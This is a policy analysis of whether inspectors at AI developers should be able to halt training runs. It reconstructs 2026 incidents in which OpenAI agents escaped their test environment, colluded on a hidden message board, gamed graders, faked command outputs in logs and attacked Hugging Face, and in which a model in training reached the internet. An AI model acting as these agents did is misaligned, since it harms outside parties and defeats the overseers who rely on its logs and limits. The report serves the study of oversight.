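# Should individual technical inspectors at AI developers be able to halt training runs?

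## What it means to halt a training run, and who can do it now

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Each new model is the product of a training run, a continuous computation that takes days to months on many thousands of chips. In 2026, some models broke out of the closed environments where their developers were training or testing them, and governments and the companies began to bring outside technical experts into the firms. These developments have raised the question of who should be able to order a halt to a run.

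There are two competing answers to the question of who should be able to order a halt. In the first, an inspector has stop authority, the legal power to order that an activity stop at once. An inspector here is a public official with legal powers who works at the site or visits it regularly. In the second, the inspector only reports, and the order comes from the agency's politically appointed head or the senior officials who decide in that person's name.

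AI companies do not yet have inspectors in this sense, only embedded evaluators, who are private experts admitted by agreement with the company. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would get employee-like access, the first arrangement of its kind according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. No law requires a company to admit such evaluators or lets them stop anything.

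An inspector can act in the minutes that a report needs to reach a head office, but one person can also misread an alarm or misuse the power before anybody checks the order. Expertise is mostly on site, with the person who has read the logs. Inspectors who share a building with the people they oversee risk capture, which means drifting towards the firm's interests or outlook, though politicians have their own ties to the companies. A halt also leaves chips idle and gives competitors time to gain ground. Somebody has to answer to the public for it, which an appointed head does more directly than a civil servant.

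### What happens during a training run

Training sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that make up the model. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model text in batches. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then computes the loss L, the average of −log p over the batch, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights and η sets the size of the step. The chips repeat this process an enormous number of times.

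The loss is also used to calculate a common measure called perplexity, which equals e to the power L (with natural logarithms). A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI wants to base industry-wide capability limits on perplexity together with other tests, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. An inspector watching the loss fall during training would therefore have no agreed value at which to halt the run.

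A reinforcement learning (RL) run starts from a pretrained model. Software gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a flaw in a test server, and the model makes many attempts at each. If a task involves tools, the model writes a command, a computer executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices made in high-scoring attempts more likely.

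A halt may need to come faster during RL with tools than during pretraining. In pretraining, a model predicts text and does not act on outside systems. If the run is dangerous, the danger lies mostly in what the finished model will be able to do, and taking a day to decide on a halt seldom changes that. During an RL run with tools, the model acts while it learns. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work because they can combine strong capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The argument for an official who can act within minutes rests almost entirely on such runs and on tests in which models use tools.

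The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state. Along with the weights, a checkpoint normally includes the running averages that guide the next adjustments and the run's position in the training data, so the run can resume where it left off. A halt loses only the work done since the last checkpoint and, in an RL run, any attempts in progress.

### Kinds of halt

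An order to "halt the run" could mean at least four things.

| Halt | What stops | What can carry on | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut tool or network access | Commands, web requests and other actions outside the model | Text output, and training on tasks without tools | Restore access, job by job |
| Stop new task attempts | All model output for that run | The surrounding program, with its chips still reserved | Authorise the job again |
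| Save and pause | The whole computation | Other runs on other chips | Load the checkpoint |
| Cancel the run | The computation and the plan to continue it | Use of earlier checkpoints, unless someone deletes them | Start afresh, or from an old checkpoint |

OpenAI used more than one of these in the summer of 2026. In July its agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping model output in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then allowed the jobs to resume one at a time. By mid-August it had also suspended RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding off on starting its largest planned RL run. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent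 of any security incident, InfoCom reported. A law that let an inspector stop only "a run in progress" would not cover these last two cases, because no computation had started.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central switch for the second kind of halt. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job gets an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks the identifier with Control Room and refuses the request if someone has ended the job. The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds, a delay caused by a cache of recent permissions. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the surrounding program may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. An RL run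 then cannot learn, because it needs fresh attempts from the model. This design would not by itself stop pretraining, which does not depend on the model generating anything. OpenAI has given no figures on how often anyone has used the switch or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitoring program has decided to halt the run. On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached the internet by exploiting a fault in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run failed to stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand only about two and a half hours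 later. OpenAI admitted to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Most of the delay came after a person had begun reviewing the alert. An inspector with clear authority might have shortened it, but so might a working automatic stop or a plainer rule for the company's own staff.

### Copies outside the run

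Halting a training run prevents the developer from completing the next version of the model but doesn't affect versions that already exist. A checkpoint is a set of files that a company can load on other machines during training or after it ends. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own test environments and find the gaps, in guidelines that cover only RL training, not deployment.

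Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before or without public release, widens the exposure. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that OpenAI employees can give such models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Internally deployed copies keep working when training stops, though some have separate controls. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a single long working session. The user, who wants the work finished, can then review the alert and decide whether to resume.

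Ben Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says in KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (2026) that cutting the power works for an assembly line because the machines are in one place, whereas a model can run on many machines in data centres around the world. This objection has been somewhat weaker for a company's central research cluster since Control Room, but it still applies to copies elsewhere.

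The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so an order halting only training runs would not have stopped them. To cover the events that prompted the debate, the statute has to include tests and internal deployment, whoever holds the authority to order a halt.

### Decisions inside the companies

At OpenAI, fairly junior people can stop a single job. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitor, itself an AI model, can also send the stop command to the Control Room system, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

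A company's top leadership decides on longer halts. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Leadership decides after a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause at that level, and the August halt as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. OpenAI has since been rewriting the framework. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment and from there to outside users, with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board overseeing the process.

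Anthropic names its decision-makers more exactly. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and the development plans that follow from them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves in one situation, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, but the policy's governance rules give them no power to stop a run.

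Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk. A later revision added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

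How much the February rewrite took away is debatable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said in advance that it might do so if rivals did not follow. Anthropic's promise was weak protection even before the rewrite because the company could withdraw it, which is one reason to want the power to halt training held outside the company.

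But the competition argument also applies to inspectors from outside the company. If an inspector posted to a single firm halts its run for months, the firm's rivals gain the lead, and the inspector cannot judge from that one site whether those rivals are safer. An agency's leadership can at least look across the industry. The argument does not apply to halting a run for a few hours after a model has escaped its test environment.

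### Powers outside the companies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the closest thing to an official power over frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, it has exclusive jurisdiction over providers of general-purpose models and delegates the work to its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The Commission can demand documents, and it can also evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and request access down to the source code, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. These experts have nearly the access an inspector would, but no authority to halt a training run.

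The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets out what the Commission may do after an evaluation. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model. It may also request "mitigation measures" if the evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make commitments from that dialogue binding. The Act also lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply with its requests.

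The list does not include halting a training run. A lawyer might argue that a pause counts as a mitigation measure, and the wording does not exclude it. Even then, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, so the power would suit a slow risk in a known model far better than an escape in progress. The power would also belong to the Commission as an institution, so no single official on site could use it.

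The US government has less power to intervene. Under voluntary agreements, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from five leading developers before release, but it cannot compel disclosure or block a release, The Next Web reported. A bill in Congress would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A California state report of 16 November 2026 proposed emergency halt orders that would take effect immediately, a power the state now lacks, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Both proposals would give the decision to government rather than to an on-site inspector.

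The government may not need legal power to stop a run. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes a system of "government by phone call", in which the White House says what it wants and companies comply because they don't want to risk the consequences of refusing. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would risk their stock market listings by suing. If he is right, a senior official in Washington could probably get a run stopped today, with no statute limiting the request and no procedure for challenging it. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the administration has already used export controls against one leading developer with little justification.

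Leicht would build on this by having the government secure places inside the laboratories for private evaluators. They would have almost no authority of their own, but could phone an official able to intervene. He prefers private experts partly because he thinks government lacks the talent, and partly because he finds placing officials inside companies too intrusive, as he says the Chinese Communist Party does across most of its industry. His scheme is a version of the second answer, with an embedded evaluator in place of the inspector, and its speed would depend on the official who takes the call.

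## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: would an inspector have acted sooner?

The case for giving an inspector stop authority rests largely on speed, and the July 2026 incident is documented well enough to test that claim. OpenAI's agents, models that work through a task with tools and little supervision, attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that the agents were part of on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and did not identify the target until the next day. Whether an inspector would have acted sooner depends on what caused the delay.

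Two reports dated 26 August 2026 cover the events. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains a table of events timed to the minute. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt was on contract from the research group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from their report.

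That scope left out OpenAI's own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7–13 July. The investigators say it began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. What we know about which OpenAI employees noticed what, and when, therefore depends on the company's own account.

### The timeline

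The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, left their test environment and reached the internet.

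OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, according to Wijk and colleagues, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task.

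| Date (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving one another messages on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | Agents get around the block on internet access. At about this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym evaluation. On-call staff advise that it need not stop |
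| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the server. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again at 00:06 and set up a new message board by 16:01 |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's systems first give up internal data at 04:38. Agents run their first command there at 16:07 |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
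| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 points to unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and blocks ExploitGym entirely |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face's own records support the dates of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. The earliest were preparations on other parties' systems.

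Nobody at OpenAI ended the attack. Many of the agents' runs finished at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the METR investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen passwords and keys it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack.

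Containment took even longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint in use and shut that down on 29 July. An inspector's order to halt "the run" would have had to cover these copies too.

### Where the time went

The first move to stop the agents came on 19 July, 11 days and 17 hours after they returned to the internet on 8 July. Such a delay can include time before anyone can see the behaviour, time before anyone recognises it as dangerous, and time before someone with authority acts. Giving inspectors the authority to stop a run shortens only the last of these.

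Nearly all of the July delay was in detecting what the agents were doing. OpenAI's technical report lists no alert between the agents' return to the internet and 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days later. OpenAI had the evidence, because its systems stored the agents' commands and written reasoning. But the company mainly monitored such reasoning when employees used models for coding, and much less in research work such as this evaluation.

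How long recognition took depends on where the count begins. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the sighting in late May and 22 days after the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. Responders then took 5 hours and 34 minutes, about 2 per cent of the whole delay, to investigate and begin the shutdown. OpenAI has not published when they concluded that the evaluation was dangerous, but any wait for authority to shut it down can have lasted no longer than that.

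Those hours did matter to OpenAI. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the company's cloud systems, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. By 16:48 they had created an administrator account. An official who stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented most of this, but would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack on it was long over.

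The alert also arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, the attack began on a Saturday, and responders opened the incident over the server outage on a Sunday. An inspector who kept office hours would have missed all of them. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness, and "one inspector acting alone" can only mean whichever of them is on duty.

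### What an inspector could have seen

Someone with an employee's access could in principle have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. The agents wrote openly about their plans to cheat. Anyone who opened the right transcript on 9 July would have understood that something was wrong.

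An inspector's main difficulty would have been finding the right transcript. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents already known to have used the board, and some 1.2 million entries from the board. They used roughly $400,000 of model time and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An inspector in July would have faced tens of thousands of agents without knowing which to look at.

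Some of the records were also false, because agents had faked the result of a command in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators saw only small tests of the technique but could not rule out having missed larger ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because an inspector would depend on those logs when deciding whether to halt.

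Hugging Face detected the attack because it was monitoring its own systems with an AI model, which sorted security signals and flagged the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Other models then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Even so, the agents had moved through several groups of its machines over the weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

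OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim was made in hindsight, and checking it was outside the METR investigators' remit. But a critic of the company also argues, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, that reasonable monitoring, including what OpenAI already runs on its customers' traffic, would have caught the agents. If OpenAI is right, there would have been a full day to decide, and agency leadership could have used it as effectively as an inspector.

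### The warnings in May and June

An inspector might have been more useful before July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and responders found the board again on 27 June. Yet in early July the leaders in charge of incident response still did not appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered. An inspector who could talk to every team, and whose only job was to look for danger, might have connected the two sightings.

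That is an argument for having an inspector on site, and it is almost as strong if the inspector can only report. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the breach of Hugging Face, so a minister or agency head who received a clear warning at the end of June would have had plenty of time to act.

OpenAI's staff investigated the activity on 27 June, linked it to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue because they judged that a stop was unnecessary, not because they lacked the power to stop it. An inspector would have had to overrule them on the same evidence. An outsider with no stake in the results might have been more cautious. But OpenAI describes cheating by models as a constant problem in training and testing, so an inspector who halted every run in which it appeared would halt many that posed no danger. The company has not said how many similar alerts turned out to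 be harmless.

A short halt might have achieved little anyway. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations after the outage, repaired the weaknesses it had found, and resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, the agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. To prevent the attack, an inspector would have needed to keep the evaluation closed until somebody was monitoring it properly. There is time for a senior official to decide on such a condition for restarting, because the agents are not running in the meantime.

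### Training runs and evaluations

An inspector who could halt only training runs could not have stopped the July evaluation, but could have halted the training that shaped the agents. The mid-May exchanges took place in training runs, and OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and get onto the internet. In one of the runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The scoring sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which made it more likely to recur.

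An inspector who had halted that run in late May might have changed the model that OpenAI tested in July. However, OpenAI measured these trends only after the attack, by searching old records with improved tools, so in May an inspector's only evidence would have been one team's sighting.

The model that escaped on 20 September 2026 was in a training run. OpenAI had given it a search task without live internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model found a way to reach a public chatbot, tested it by asking for the capital of France, and then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task. This time a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but the automatic stop had failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused other work on its most capable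 models.

| Part of the delay | July 2026 | 20 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until someone could see the behaviour | 11.5 days | At most 18 minutes |
| Until someone recognised it as dangerous | Within the 5.5 hours below, though staff had seen warnings since May | Unclear, within the 2.5 hours below |
| Until someone with authority acted | At most 5.5 hours | At most 2.5 hours |

In September, roughly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had begun to look at the alert, when stop authority could have helped. In July, the agents took eleven and a half hours to get from Hugging Face's first leaked data to running commands on its machines. A delay of two and a half hours is more than a fifth of that time. The September agent did far less damage, since its only known outside activity was asking a chatbot questions.

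OpenAI had announced a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert a month earlier, as Fortune reported. If the limit covered this alert, it required a halt about two hours before staff ordered one. OpenAI had also promised in August to make clear who decides on a pause, but in September its staff were still unsure whether to stop. An inspector who saw the same alert could have enforced the company's deadline without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

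A duty officer at the agency, with live access to the alerts and permission to order a halt, could have met the 30-minute limit as well as an inspector stationed at OpenAI. Because 20 September was a Sunday, the agency's head probably could not have met it unless the duty officer already had the power to act.

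## The training pauses of August and September 2026: what a halt costs

A duty officer with 30 minutes to decide will sometimes halt a run over a false alarm. How much that matters depends on what a halt costs. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training between July and September 2026. Both have described what stopped and for how long, but neither has given a figure for the cost.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

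OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company announced the pause on 18 August without saying when it had begun. The pause covered some of the training for Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI suspected that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical level.

Some larger RL runs, meant for future versions of Astra, had to wait longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place, the company restarted the large run it had been holding back. OpenAI had earlier called this run "planned", so it is unclear whether any of it had taken place before that date. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

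Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its new safeguards. Some of the Astra work already met the new security standard. The rest stayed paused until engineers had moved it to better-protected systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI made the decision itself, and its announcement does not name any individual. The company seems only to have informed the government. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

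OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That includes the engineering work as well as the halt. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, without saying by how long. Some of that time went into stopping customers from misusing the model, which OpenAI would have had to do before release anyway, so the delay to Astra doesn't measure the effect of a two-week halt.

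### OpenAI's September pause

After stopping the run that had reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI widened the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and to their use with tools, Business Standard reported. This was again the company's own decision.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the escape. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to around 25 September, which would mean the wider pause lasted about six days.

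During the pause, OpenAI used some of its chips to run teams of agents, powered by the models best at hacking, that looked for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines (simulated computers that keep one job apart from another), according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI wanted these tests done before it restarted training. An inspector who banned all use of the strongest models would have blocked them, so a halt order needs an exception for work that makes a restart safe.

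OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, even though its scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company therefore lost everything it had spent on training that model beyond any reusable checkpoint. It has not said how large the run was.

The September pause was broad even though OpenAI considered the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The company's safety case, its argument that training could proceed safely, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. When this assumption turned out to be false for one run, it came into doubt for other runs behind the same network controls, which is how a minor escape can lead to an expensive halt.

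In November, OpenAI said it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It conceded that its new requirements slow releases, but did not say how much the September pause contributed.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's halt was narrower. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, the company paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for unreleased models. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with tools and scoring, that a model trains on. The pause lasted "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones.

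By 31 August most RL training had resumed. Some environments still needed a manual review, and others needed a better version of the software that detects escape attempts. Anthropic did not name a decision-maker or report any cost or effect on releases. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that neither company was stopping development altogether.

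### Idle chips

The most direct cost of a halt is chips that do no useful work. If N is the number of chips, p the cost of a chip per hour, h the length of the halt in hours and r the share of chips that the company can put to other work, then

idle cost = N × p × h × (1 − r)

A training run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour would use $200,000 of chip time an hour, or $4.8 million a day. The chip count and price are illustrative assumptions; at $4 an hour, the cost would double.

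| Length of halt | All chips idle | 70% of chips put to other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | $100,000 | Too short to reassign many chips |
| 2.5 hours | $500,000 | Too short to reassign many chips |
| 1 day | $4.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 11 days | $53 million | $16 million |
| 14 days | $67 million | $20 million |
| 6 weeks | $202 million | $60 million |

A company that owns its chips has already paid for them, so a halt saves it little beyond electricity. It can limit the loss by giving the chips other work, which is easier when the halt covers a single run. In September, with most work on its strongest models paused at once, OpenAI had fewer other jobs to give its chips. A broad halt is therefore likely to cost more per chip than a narrow one.

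On these figures, halting the September run as soon as a person began reviewing the alert would have prevented two and a half hours of uncontrolled activity. If the alert had been false, the halt would have cost about $500,000. The real run may have been much smaller.

### Lost work and restarts

A halt loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which is a small cost if the company saves often. If it saves every hour and the halt comes at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average, or $100,000 in the example. Saving just before the halt avoids nearly all of this loss.

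Large training runs often stop for ordinary reasons, so developers have to be good at restarting them. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes 54 days of pretraining on as many as 16,384 chips. The run stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, mostly because of hardware faults. Only three of the stops needed substantial manual work, and more than 90 per cent of the time still went to useful training.

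Less than a tenth of 54 days is under 130 hours, or an average of less than 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops, including the repeated work and the restart. Seventeen minutes of the 100,000-chip run would cost about $57,000.

At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop unexpectedly about 47 times a day. If each stop still took 17 minutes, the run would lose more than half its time. A developer at that scale needs much faster recovery than Meta had in 2024, and the same recovery systems would help it resume after an inspector's halt.

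The comparison has limits. Meta's figures come from pretraining, but the case for an urgent halt concerns RL with tools, where a sudden stop can also waste attempts that have been running for hours. A run stopped by a broken chip can restart as soon as software has replaced the chip, whereas after a safety halt somebody has to decide that it is safe to continue.

Deciding whether work could resume took up much of the time in the 2026 halts. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly after the July halt, but some of its jobs needed changes before they could resume. Anthropic had to review environments by hand. A statute that let an inspector halt a run without specifying who must clear it to resume, or how soon, would leave most of the delay uncontrolled.

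Preparing for a restart also takes people away from other projects. Earlier in 2026, in an effort separate from its August pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company did this without an order to halt, so an inspector's order might only make such work happen sooner.

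New safeguards can eventually cost more than the halt that led to them. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as producing the model output it monitors. If half of the 100,000 chips in the example were producing such output, monitoring would need another 10,000 chips, at $480,000 a day. After 140 days that would total $67 million, the same as leaving the whole cluster idle for two weeks.

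A halt can also save money if the run is going wrong. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model had started to game its scoring. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the problem and changed the environments. Three days of the example run would be worth $14.4 million. If somebody had stopped the Mythos Preview run after one day, Anthropic would have discarded two fewer days of work.

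### Delay and ground lost to rivals

A halt delays a model's release only if training then finishes after the other work needed for release. Suppose a run is due to finish ten days before the safety tests and customer protections are ready. A three-day halt would not delay the release, and a 14-day halt would delay it by four days. OpenAI was still building Astra's protections while parts of the model's training were paused, so some of those two weeks may not have delayed its release.

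If a halt delays a release, the company loses the extra profit the new model would have earned in that time. In the example, this loss exceeds the cost of the idle chips if the model would have added more than $4.8 million a day in profit, or about $1.75 billion a year. If the company has put 70 per cent of the chips to other work, the threshold falls to about $525 million a year. A successful model from a leading company could plausibly exceed that.

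Some of that profit is only delayed. The company loses it for good if customers sign with a competitor in the meantime, or if a competitor's next model appears on schedule and shortens the new model's time in the lead. Either is unlikely to result from a halt of a few hours, but a halt of several months could lead to both.

The pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to how far a company falls behind its rivals when it halts training, because they overlapped. OpenAI and Anthropic each had some RL training on hold in August, so each fell behind the other less than it would have by halting alone. When an inspector stops one company's run, its rivals can keep training. Anthropic argues for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. That would limit how far participants fall behind each other, but companies that didn't take part would still gain on them.

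President Trump opposes a slowdown partly because of foreign competition. In September he said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes". If the lead is that large, a halt of a day or two would barely reduce it. His objection is stronger against long halts or repeated short ones.

### When short halts become expensive

A company could accept this arithmetic and still object to letting an inspector order even short halts, because it cannot know how many there will be.

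The cost of halts depends at least as much on their length as on their number. Fourteen half-hour halts in a 30-day month take up seven of its 720 hours, about 1 per cent, and cost $1.4 million in the example. Restarts might add another $800,000 at Meta's figure of 17 minutes each. If an inspector needs a full day to rule out danger each time, the same 14 halts take up nearly half the month and cost $67 million, as much as one two-week pause. A run that should have taken a month then takes almost two.

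Inspectors would often have to decide whether to halt a run. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. Some incidents may have affected several organisations, and many may not have justified a halt, but an inspector would have had to consider them.

Flaws in training are also common. Anthropic spent about a month in the spring overhauling its RL environments and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. Removing the faulty environment would usually be enough, and an inspector who halted the whole run for each such flaw would rarely let it proceed.

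Frequent halts could also make monitoring worse. Staff who expect every alert to stop their work have a reason to explain alerts away or make the monitor less sensitive. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which left those environments in training for longer. The company did not say whether pressure to keep work moving contributed to these dismissals.

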